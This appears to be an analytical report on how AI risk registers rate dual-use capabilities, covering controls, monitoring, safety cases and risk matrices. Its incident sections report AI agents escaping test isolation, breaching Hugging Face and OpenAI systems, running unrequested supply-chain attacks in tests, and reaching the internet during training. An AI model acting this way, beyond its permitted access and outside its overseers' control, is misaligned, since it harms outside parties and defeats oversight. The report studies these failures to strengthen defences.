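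The paper gives high tiers to capabilities that get around existing safeguards or reduce human oversight, so defeating a control can raise a capability's rating. However, the paper's rating rule has no step that lowers a rating because a control works.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, has a page on misuse with separate rows for severity, the effectiveness of mitigations and the trend, and doesn't combine them. Its record for biological weapons likewise has separate fields for severity, likelihood, timeframe and maturity. This layout avoids hiding a deduction for mitigations inside a combined rating, but readers still have to guess whether the severity label already allows for mitigations. One reader may lower it to account for them, while another takes it as the final rating.

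The UK government's National Risk Register rates the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for many kinds of emergency, from floods to cyberattacks. Existing defences can affect such a rating without being listed separately. For example, the likelihood of a serious flood in a town depends on the town's flood barriers. But readers can't see how much any one defence lowers the likelihood, so they can't tell how far the rating would rise if that defence failed.

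### Older frameworks had a place for controls

Assessors of dual-use biology included controls long before the current AI registers existed. In 2012, Jonathan Tucker, an arms-control scholar, published a decision framework for judging both how easily people could misuse a technology and how governable it is. Governability depended on five characteristics: the technology's form, its maturity, how far it combines several fields, how fast it is advancing and how widely it has spread between countries. For example, software that anyone can copy is harder to govern than a large machine from a single supplier. Two technologies with the same potential for misuse could therefore call for very different policies.

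The US National Academies went further in 2018 and made controls part of the level of concern itself. DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024), in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, describe the four factors in that framework, which the Academies wrote for the US Department of Defense:

- how usable the technology is
- how usable the result would be as a weapon
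- what the actors would need
- the potential for mitigation

The Academies used these factors to rank kinds of research. Recreating known disease-causing viruses came near the top, and using gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a population) to modify humans came last. They also recommended that the department check whether existing systems could detect and identify an attack with an engineered organism. An assessor needs that kind of information to judge whether mitigation would work.

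Neither framework shows how well controls currently work. "Potential for mitigation" can include a vaccine that nobody has made, and a technology can count as governable even if nobody governs it. But both at least required the assessor to write something about controls. Engineers have methods that record controls in more detail. In failure mode and effects analysis, which Ziosi and colleagues mention, engineers divide a system into parts and list how each part could fail, the cause, the effect and the controls that address it. This makes it easy to notice a failure with no controls listed.

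### A capability level under the heading "risk"

Controls often disappear when someone copies a rating from one document to another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares developers' thresholds, quotes OpenAI's definition of a High biological capability. That definition doesn't mention whether the released product would refuse to help. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the threshold, but it treated the model as High to be cautious. A register that lists GPT-5 as "High" under biological risk therefore makes a cautious assumption about what the model can do look like a finding about how dangerous it is.

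The paper's own method shows what the copied level leaves out. It uses an attack tree, a diagram that divides an attack into steps and alternatives. The expected harm is a sum over all the tree's end points:

expected harm = Σ (probability of end point × harm at end point)

Suppose one end point has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and would cause $10bn of harm. It adds $10m a year to expected harm. If a DNA company's screening stops half of these attacks, this falls to $5m, but the model's capability level stays the same.

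Specialists also use the word "risk" loosely. The CLTR post *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, recommends "risk assessments" that draw on the literature and on stakeholders to assess what the tools can do. This is a sensible way to study many small tools that would be expensive to test one by one. But a reader who knows only the term "risk assessment" would expect it to cover safeguards and the likelihood of attack.

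The labels in the Global Risk Index have also changed as people cited them. Zakaria calls the top class "Recommended action", which is advice. RAND calls it "Red" and explains that this indicates high concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same tools as having high misuse potential because of their capabilities and accessibility. That description is accurate, but someone citing it may keep "high" and drop the explanation.

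### Tests with the controls off

On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they depend on, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the assigned task.

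The Next Web's headline was "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests". The word "simulated" matters because OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company two months earlier. The article reported that the classifiers were off, but someone who read only the headline wouldn't know that.

The result is useful evidence about the model, but it can't be a rating of the product. If the classifiers stopped nine out of ten such runs, the rate would fall to about 2.9%. They might stop far fewer, especially if they mainly detect dangerous requests, because the user in these runs hadn't made one. To rate the product, an assessor would need to repeat the test with the classifiers on.

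Results also depend on the test used. Astra looked more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol in the institute's test but safer in OpenAI's own test of models stuck on a very hard task, which also ran without production safeguards. A register that includes either result should list the situation tested and the controls that were off.

### Evidence that assessors can't get

An assessor may want to count a control but have no figure for how well it works, and leaving it out is easier than defending a guess. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management standards require assessors to consider how effective controls are in operation, including the chance that they fail. People in older industries have learned how well their controls work from years of use. For frontier AI, the evidence is "severely limited", because developers invented many of the controls recently and some have no sustained record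 in real conditions.

Some evidence isn't public, such as the caveats that Anthropic redacted from its August 2026 report. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Global Risk Index doesn't name its finalist tools. They think this was deliberate, since a list of the most dangerous tools could help someone misuse them. That's a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't check whether a Red tool has safeguards or has gained them since the assessment.

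Assessors also tend to rate what they already have tests for. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses dual-use risk by what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions, which could include controls. But the report leaves out several important biological abilities, including autonomous research, because they have no standard benchmarks. Controls without a standard test are likely to be left out for the same reason.

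### Controls that belong to someone else

A person who designs a dangerous protein with AI still has to make it. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but the developer of the design tool doesn't run that screening and may not know how well it works. The synthesis company may not know which tool produced a sequence. Neither is in a good position to estimate the risk that remains after both have applied their controls.

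Manlangit and colleagues examined 14 US and 4 UK laws, policies and guidelines that might apply to AI tools for protein engineering. The US screening frameworks apply when someone orders synthetic DNA, not when the AI produces a design. None of the 18 documents creates an enforceable trigger before physical production begins. The study was a hackathon project that no legal experts independently validated, so it is better evidence of when the controls apply than of what each one requires.

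Leaving DNA screening out of a rating can make a tool look more dangerous than it is, because screening stops some harmful orders. It can also hide the risk that the tool helps sequences evade screening. Zakaria describes work by Microsoft researchers who found that AI-generated sequences could get past DNA screening tools while keeping their harmful structures. The finding led to work on better detection, but it means that some design tools weaken the controls meant to contain them.

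In a hypothetical case, screening catches 95% of dangerous orders when people copy known sequences, but only 80% when they use an AI tool to redesign them. The tool therefore quadruples the share of dangerous orders that get through, from 5% to 20%. An assessor would miss this increase by ignoring screening or by assuming that it always catches 95%.

### Ratings that nobody revisits

A correct rating can go out of date when the controls change. RAND describes existing assessments of AI biological tools as "mostly static and descriptive", but the field moves quickly. Most of the 57 finalists in the Global Risk Index were less than 18 months old when the researchers studied them, so a developer could easily have released a new version or added a safeguard within a year or two of the assessment.

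The rules around the tools also change. A 2023 US executive order directed agencies to assess biological risks from AI and develop DNA screening standards. The government revoked it in January 2025, and a later order called for revising or replacing the 2024 screening framework, according to Manlangit and colleagues. A 2024 register that listed the first order as a control would now overstate the protection. An entry can therefore overstate or understate the protection, depending on how controls have changed since its last update.

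RAND is building a successor to the Index that it plans to update continuously. It will include a calculator that estimates risk from the model characteristics and deployment choices that developers enter. If those choices include who gets access and which filters are on, the successor could reflect controls that the original Index left out. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that registers also record changes between versions, which would let readers see whether a rating changed because of the model or its controls.

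### Do developers tie thresholds to controls?

Registers depend heavily on what developers publish, so the missing controls may already be missing from the developers' own policies. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

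The grading also includes a "peer ceiling", the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found at any of the twelve companies.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

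Stelling and colleagues assess the link between thresholds and controls mainly under risk analysis and evaluation. There they look for the paired indicators that Campos and colleagues proposed, and expect companies to justify each pair with a risk model. Even a hypothetical company that combined the best existing practices would score only 39% in this part, its lowest score.

Much of the difficulty comes from companies not clearly defining how much risk they would accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a defined risk tolerance, a company can list a control next to a threshold but can't show that the control is strong enough. The newer frameworks don't necessarily fix this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for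 chemical and biological weapons but, unlike earlier versions, doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed them.

The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their practice, so a company with strong controls and a vague document would score badly. The standard is also open to dispute. It comes from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, who both worked on that framework, helped to write the grading. A company that considers numerical risk estimates too unreliable to use, as Schuett and colleagues do for release decisions, loses marks for a choice it could defend. The objection about unreliable estimates is weaker for controls, because a company can measure how often jailbreaks succeed without estimating the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

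Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1m for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Promising "appropriate" safeguards carries much less legal risk than promising to block 95% of harmful requests, which a regulator can check. But an outside assessor can't use the vaguer promise to lower a rating.

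### Counting controls before they work

An assessor who tries to correct these omissions can make the opposite mistake and credit controls that don't work yet. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise future mitigations instead of specifying them in advance. For the risk that people lose control of an AI system, the companies typically described open research questions. If a register lists such plans in its controls column, readers may assume the plans already reduce the risk.

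In the worked example, the model adds $8m a year to losses without controls and $0.8m with them. Suppose the developer releases the model in January and plans to switch the controls on in July. If losses are spread evenly over the year, the model adds $4m in the first half and $0.4m in the second. The total of $4.4m is rated "medium", but a register that counted the controls from January would show $0.8m, or "low". If the developer delayed the controls until the following January, the model would add the full $8m in its first year.

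Even a control that exists may not deserve full credit. "Data governance" in a register could mean a team that checks every request for sensitive data, or a policy document that nobody has read. The assessor needs to know whether the control is planned or running, which users it covers, and when someone last tested it. For example, Anthropic's biological classifiers for a time didn't run on its contractors' chats, so a simple "yes" in the controls column would have been wrong during that period.

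## How far evidence about controls can lower a rating

An assessor can give credit for a control only if there is evidence of how well it works. People who prefer capability ratings doubt that this evidence is good enough, while people who prefer residual ratings think tests and operating records can justify a lower level.

The dispute matters most for the most capable models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on inability, meaning that the model lacks the skills to do serious harm, from those based on mitigations. Once a model has those skills, as OpenAI concluded about GPT-6 Astra, the developer can base its safety case only on mitigations.

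### Four things to measure

Four figures describe how well most controls work:

- Coverage is the share of relevant activity on which the control runs.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful requests or actions that get past the control where it does run.
- Time to detect is how long harmful activity goes on before an alert.
- Time to respond is how long it takes to stop the activity after the alert.

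A filter that checks each request before the model answers acts before any harm occurs, so its coverage and miss rate are usually enough to judge it. A monitor that reviews activity afterwards also has to be fast. If an agent can delete a database in ten minutes and the alert takes an hour, the alert comes too late to prevent the deletion, even if the monitor catches every such agent.

Assessors also need the rate of false alarms, since a classifier that blocks every request has a miss rate of zero. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, recommends that developers publish this rate and report results separately for each major version of a product, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. According to the report, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, and current evaluations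 focus largely on safeguards in the model. They don't fully cover other safeguards, such as access controls and monitoring after release, so an assessor may have a miss rate but still have to guess the other figures.

### From a test result to a claim about harm

A miss rate doesn't show how much harm will follow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for connecting the two:

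1. The developer turns a policy into a requirement. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks", with a note on which attackers the developer has in mind.
2. It lists its safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, for example by paying people to attack them, and has third parties collect or check some of that evidence.
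4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. It writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so, and shares it with outsiders for criticism.

The steps don't include a formula for converting test results into risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose one. Their testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each tester spends getting past the safeguards. A tester whose behaviour would have led to a ban carries on, but the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account. The result is a delay, which the developer uses to estimate an attacker's chance of success:

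p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here, r is the number of harmful requests the model has answered, Q is the number an attacker would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the number of weeks the attacker spends getting r requests past the safeguards. The chance of success after a given time is p_pre with the unprotected model and p_post with the protected one.

Suppose a novice spends 20 weeks on an attack and would make 10 requests a week to an unprotected model. With that model, the chance of success is 2% after 10 weeks and 5% after 20. If getting 100 requests past the safeguards takes 10 extra weeks, the novice gets only as far in 20 weeks as they would have in 10 without safeguards, so the chance of success is 2%. If the chance is 1% without AI, the model adds one percentage point with safeguards instead of four. With ten such attempts a year and $20m of damage from each success,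 the safeguards reduce the expected added loss from $8m to $2m a year. Both amounts are "medium" under the earlier cut-offs, so the level stays the same even though the safeguards prevent three-quarters of the added harm.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, though they think developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. One such assumption is that attacks are independent, but a user who finds a universal jailbreak, which works on any request, can publish it for everyone else. They therefore want developers to keep testing after release and to fix safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. In their example simulation, the risk exceeds the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough.

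That margin exists because the simulated attackers are novices who need weeks or months of help. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. It applies much better to a novice trying to make a pathogen than to a skilled hacker who needs one working exploit.

### What 300 clean tests can show

If testers try 300 times to get past a control and never succeed, they can rule out a failure rate above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not a lower one. A control with a 1% failure rate would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of showing no failures in 300 independent tests. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of tests without a failure, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests.

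The number of tests run on the controls can determine the risk level. Suppose a model would add $80m a year in losses without controls, and the share of harm that gets through equals the controls' failure rate. After 300 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, so the added loss could be as high as $0.8m, which is "low". After only 100 such tests, the limit is 3% and the loss could be $2.4m, which is "medium". A cautious assessor should use the upper limit, since zero observed failures doesn't mean a failure rate of zero.

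Tests with few runs can miss even fairly common behaviour. In the AI Security Institute's challenge mentioned earlier, models acted against real targets in ten of 122 runs. At that rate, a test of 20 runs would show no such action about 18% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real attacks. If the 300 attempts are variations on ten ideas, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and ten tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, and they repeat and share whatever works, so a control that stopped 99% of the testers' requests may stop almost none from people who have a new jailbreak.

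If a filter misses 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning anything from the failures. Halving the miss rate lowers that chance to 39%. Banning the attacker after five attempts lowers it to about 5%, if the ban works. An assessor who tests only the filter would overlook the ban, the most useful control in this example.

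In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, makes no claim about which combination of safeguards is best, because measuring how well safeguards resist new kinds of attack is still an active area of research.

### Test isolation that failed

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened because a control OpenAI relied on, the test environment's isolation from the internet, failed. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the agents reached the internet and exchanged messages that the isolation should have prevented. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. OpenAI began a security response on 5 July, the day after an internal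 service that the agents were using failed.

Before the incident, an assessor might have treated the isolation as fully effective and concluded that the agents' hacking skills posed almost no risk to outsiders. Business Today reports that the break-in made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions weren't strong enough. OpenAI has since concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models.

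The incident also shows why an assessor can't always rate a capability and a control separately and then combine the results. The agents used the ability being tested to defeat the control meant to contain it. A sandbox that contained last year's model may fail to contain a more capable one, so evidence about this kind of control becomes weaker as models improve.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also mentions a different failure, which Anthropic disclosed the same month. In the three misconfigured tests described earlier, the isolation wasn't properly in place to begin with.

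A configuration mistake reduces a control's coverage without changing its miss rate. More jailbreak tests on a correctly configured copy wouldn't reveal the mistake, so someone has to check the live system's settings.

These incidents are enough to reject an assumed failure rate of zero for test isolation. Estimating the actual rate would also require the number of comparable tests that ran without trouble.

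### OpenAI's layered protections

OpenAI responded by relying less on any single control. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four kinds of protection: training models to behave as intended (alignment), isolating them, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The mix changes at each stage of a model's life, and the model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next.

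| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in closed environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' daily work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

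During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models offline. It also tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once a model is deployed internally, it can affect OpenAI's own systems directly, and the company depends more on alignment and monitoring.

OpenAI has published targets and results for the speed of its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under targets OpenAI set in August, the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

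On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. Detection was well within the target, but if the August rule applied to this alert, the response was much too slow. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

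OpenAI's newer central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if researchers haven't written a stop function into their own programs, and frontier models also stop if the control system becomes unavailable. But if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even a response as slow as September's would have come before the breach. The replay is good evidence that the new system would catch a repeat of the incident,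 but weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of escape, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system.

These results don't show what share of harmful actions the monitors miss, because OpenAI can count only the incidents its monitors caught and those that caused visible damage. To estimate that share, testers have to plant known cases and see how many the monitors find. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

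### Published miss rates for misuse controls

There seems to be no public miss rate for the classifiers that developers currently use against biological and cyber misuse. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, where Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% implies a miss rate of 8.5%.

If 8.5% of harm also got through in practice, the added loss from the model in the worked example would fall from $8m to $0.68m, or from "medium" to "low". However, an attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The result comes from OpenAI's own set of requests and doesn't show how much account bans would help. It's reasonable evidence that Astra resists these jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not enough to support a particular level of residual risk.

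Other evidence is more encouraging but less precise. In the outside assessment *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the author says OpenAI and especially Anthropic have decent evidence that their classifiers are fairly robust against biological misuse, but doesn't think the evidence amounts to a full safety case.

### DNA screening before and after an update

DNA screening, a control in society, has clearer results. The Microsoft study mentioned earlier, published in *Science* in 2025, tested screening software on AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the software was tested on more than 75,000 variants and didn't catch them consistently. According to Microsoft's page on the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design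 tools* (2025), thousands went undetected.

The researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and improve the software, as co-author Eric Horvitz describes on his page *The Paraphrase Project*. After the update, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The result from before the update covers all the variants, not just the most dangerous ones, so an assessor can't subtract one figure from the other to measure the improvement.

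This is still better evidence than most AI developers provide. The researchers tested several tools on a large, known set of cases, found a serious weakness, and tested again after the repair. But the sequences were computer predictions, and nobody knows how the resulting proteins would perform in the real world, so the 3% is not the share of working weapons that would get through.

An assessor can count this screening toward a lower rating for a biological design tool only if an attacker would have to order DNA from a company that uses the updated software. The assessor should also give the date of the test, because the software might miss sequences from a newer design tool more often.

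### Published and stolen weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can avoid or remove most of the developer's controls, so an assessor should give those controls little or no credit. The model in the worked example would then add about $8m a year instead of $0.8m.

Filtered training data may still justify a somewhat lower rating, and so may controls in society. Clymer and colleagues would account for society's controls by lowering their estimate of the damage from each successful attack or of the chance that an attack succeeds.

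Controls on a private tool can become less useful even if they work perfectly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that many biological tools are openly available, while others rely on restricted access, licences or filtered data. It warns that general AI systems may increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of the restricted tools from public resources. If that happens, restricting the original tool prevents less harm.

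Theft has much the same effect as publication, except that fewer people get the model. *Addressing Misuse* explains that stolen weights could let attackers bypass the controls on a deployed model. The AI Security Institute's five steps don't cover security against theft, and METR (2025) lists weight security and deployment mitigations as separate elements of developers' frameworks. Theft and misuse of a deployed model are different problems, so it makes sense to test the protections against them separately, but a rating of residual risk has to combine the results.

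Suppose there is a 10% chance that criminals steal the weights at the start of the year and can then do the full $8m of added damage. Otherwise, the controls hold the added loss to $0.8m. The expected loss is 90% of $0.8m plus 10% of $8m, or $1.52m, which raises the rating from "low" to "medium". The expected loss would stay below $1m only if the chance of theft were under about 2.8%.

Clymer and colleagues' example relies on a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That judgement is hard to accept for a model that a foreign intelligence service would want. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that protecting weights from states is much harder than protecting them from hacker groups. A developer may therefore have good evidence for lowering its rating of the risk from ordinary criminals but almost none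 for doing the same with states.

### What a lower rating would need

Good test results for the controls could support a lower rating for novices who need weeks of help through a developer's own service, because the developer has time to notice them and fix weaknesses in the controls. The case is much weaker for experts who need only a few answers, agents that can do damage within minutes, and states that might steal the weights. For these threats, the assessor should keep the rating assigned without counting the developer's controls unless there is specific evidence that the controls work.

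Someone other than the developer should test the controls, with the same access and information as a realistic attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers large sums for getting past the safeguards and giving them no other incentives, such as company shares. The release of Claude Fable shows why outside testing needs to be a regular arrangement. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, US officials worried that users could get around the model's safeguards, but raised this informally because there was no lasting system for evaluating such models.

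The rating also needs a test date, an expiry date and a condition that cancels the reduction early. Here is an invented example of a register entry.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Added loss without controls | $8m a year, "medium" |
| Added loss with controls | Up to $0.8m a year, "low" |
| Scope | Novices using the public service |
| Evidence | An outside laboratory made 600 independent attempts in March; 45 got through |
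| Expiry | 30 September, or the release of a more capable model if earlier |
| Cancelled if | A public jailbreak remains unfixed for seven days, the classifier is off for any public users, or someone steals the weights |

The 45 successes are 7.5% of the attempts. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be just under 10%, so the entry allows for a loss of $0.8m rather than $0.6m. The entry would still need separate evidence that the classifier covers all public users.

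The expiry date protects against gradual changes that nobody reports. Feakins and colleagues recall that in 2008 a safety engineer criticised "safety case shelf-ware", documents that people write and then leave unused. A cancelling condition deals with sudden changes. The AI Security Institute identifies useful conditions, including new agent software and newly discovered ways around safeguards. If a condition occurs, the rating in the register should return to "medium" immediately and stay there until someone has tested the controls again.

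## What ordinal severity levels can and cannot support

In the register entry above, the rating fell from "medium" to "low" because the assessor had the yearly loss in dollars before and after the controls and could compare both figures with a cut-off. Many registers contain only labels. An assessor using one of these can't subtract strong controls from a "high" capability rating, even if the evidence for the controls is good and the labels are replaced with numbers.

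### Four kinds of scale

A British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) answered that measurement means assigning numerals to things by a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale.

| Scale | What the numbers establish | Example | Statistics it allows |
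|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same or different | Numbers on football shirts | Counts, the most common value |
| Ordinal | Which of two things is greater | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | Length, weight | All of them, including percentage comparisons |

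Each scale also allows everything listed in the rows above it. A yearly loss in dollars is on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that one loss is twice as large as another. "Low", "medium" and "high" are on an ordinal scale.

Under Stevens's rule, people should use only statistics that don't depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates this with length, which people can record equally well in inches or centimetres. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres, so "twice as long" is a fact about the planks.

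An ordinal scale specifies only the order of its levels. An assessor can code low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 2 and 5 or 1, 4 and 5 are just as correct. Suppose company X has one capability rated "low" and one rated "high", while company Y has two rated "medium". Their average levels are equal under the first coding (2 each), but X's is higher under the second (3 against 2) and Y's is higher under the third (4 against 3). Nothing in the register favors one coding over the others, so the average risk level doesn't show which company is more dangerous.

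Stevens accepted such averages, writing that they often lead to "fruitful results" in psychology and are wrong only to the extent that the gaps between levels are unequal. That defence works for a questionnaire whose levels are roughly evenly spaced, but it works badly for risk, where the gaps can be enormous. In the worked example, "medium" covers losses from $1m to $10m, and "high" covers everything above that.

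### Why "high" minus "strong" doesn't equal "low"

Suppose an assessor codes "high" as 3 and "strong controls" as 2, subtracts, and gets 1, which means "low". If the assessor had coded "high" as 5, the result would have been 3, between "medium" and "high". Both codings keep the levels in order, so the result depends on a choice of numbers unrelated to the model or its controls.

Dollar figures show what strong controls really do to a level. The controls in this table always block 90% of the added harm.

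| Added loss without controls | Added loss with controls | Change of level |
|---|---|---|
| $2m | $0.2m | Medium to low |
| $8m | $0.8m | Medium to low |
| $12m | $1.2m | High to medium |
| $80m | $8m | High to medium |
| $500m | $50m | None, still high |

The same controls lower the rating by one level in four rows and leave it unchanged in the last. With these cut-offs, controls that block 90% cannot lower a "high" risk to "low", because a tenth of anything above $10m is more than $1m. An assessor who writes "high, but with strong controls, so low" therefore implies that the controls block more than 90%.

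Canada's impact assessment uses points instead of labels, but the points come from questionnaire answers, so the 15% it deducts for controls isn't an estimate of how much harm those controls prevent.

Subtracting levels can work if the scale is designed for it. If every level covers a tenfold range of losses, such as $1m to $10m and $10m to $100m, controls that block 90% of losses always lower a risk by exactly one level, and controls that block 99% lower it by two. Subtraction wouldn't work for levels defined only in words, because they don't correspond to ranges of dollar amounts.

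### Multiplying likelihood by severity

A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood level and a severity level into one rating. Many organisations number the levels and multiply them, which causes the same problem as subtracting them.

Suppose an assessor measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale into equal thirds, labeled "low", "medium" and "high". Risk A has a likelihood of 0.34 and a severity of 0.34, which puts it just inside "medium" on both scales. Its expected harm is about 0.12. Risk B has a "low" likelihood of 0.32 and a "high" severity of 0.99, so its expected harm is about 0.32, or 2.7 times that of A.

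| Numbers for low, medium and high | Score for A | Score for B | Which ranks as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | A |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 5 = 5 | B |
| 3, 2, 1 (a lower score is worse) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | B |

With the most common numbering, the smaller risk ranks first. The order also depends on the cut-offs. If the assessor moves the line between "low" and "medium" from 0.33 to 0.35, A becomes "low" on both scales and scores 1, while B still scores 3.

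Organisations make these choices differently. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, who collected 30 oil and gas papers that recommended and demonstrated risk matrices. In five of the papers a lower score is worse, and in the rest a higher score is worse. When Thomas and colleagues varied the width of the categories, a small change could rearrange the ranking. They found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions.

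Another criticism is that matrices distort differences in the size of losses. In one matrix, any loss above $20m counts as "catastrophic" and scores 6, so an accident costing just over $20m gets the same score as one costing $50bn, about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil spill. This matters a lot for dual-use capabilities. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50bn is an expected loss of $50m, whereas an even chance of losing just over $20m is an expected loss of about $10m. The matrix ranks the even chance higher because it is more likely and has the same severity score, although its expected loss is about a fifth as large.

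### Cox's three conditions

Tony Cox, a risk analyst, examined whether a better design could avoid such mistakes. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through his proof, sets out three conditions that a matrix with green, yellow and red cells should meet:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
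- **Betweenness:** if likelihood and severity both rise gradually, the rating doesn't jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour, at least as far as red and green are concerned.

These conditions rule out most designs. Risks of equal size lie on a curve, because a lower likelihood can make up for a higher severity, but the edges of cells are straight. If a red cell shares an edge with a green one, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge crosses it, so some risks in the green cell are larger than some in the red cell. Red and green cells therefore can't share an edge, and a matrix with only two colours can't meet the conditions.

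For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one design is left.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

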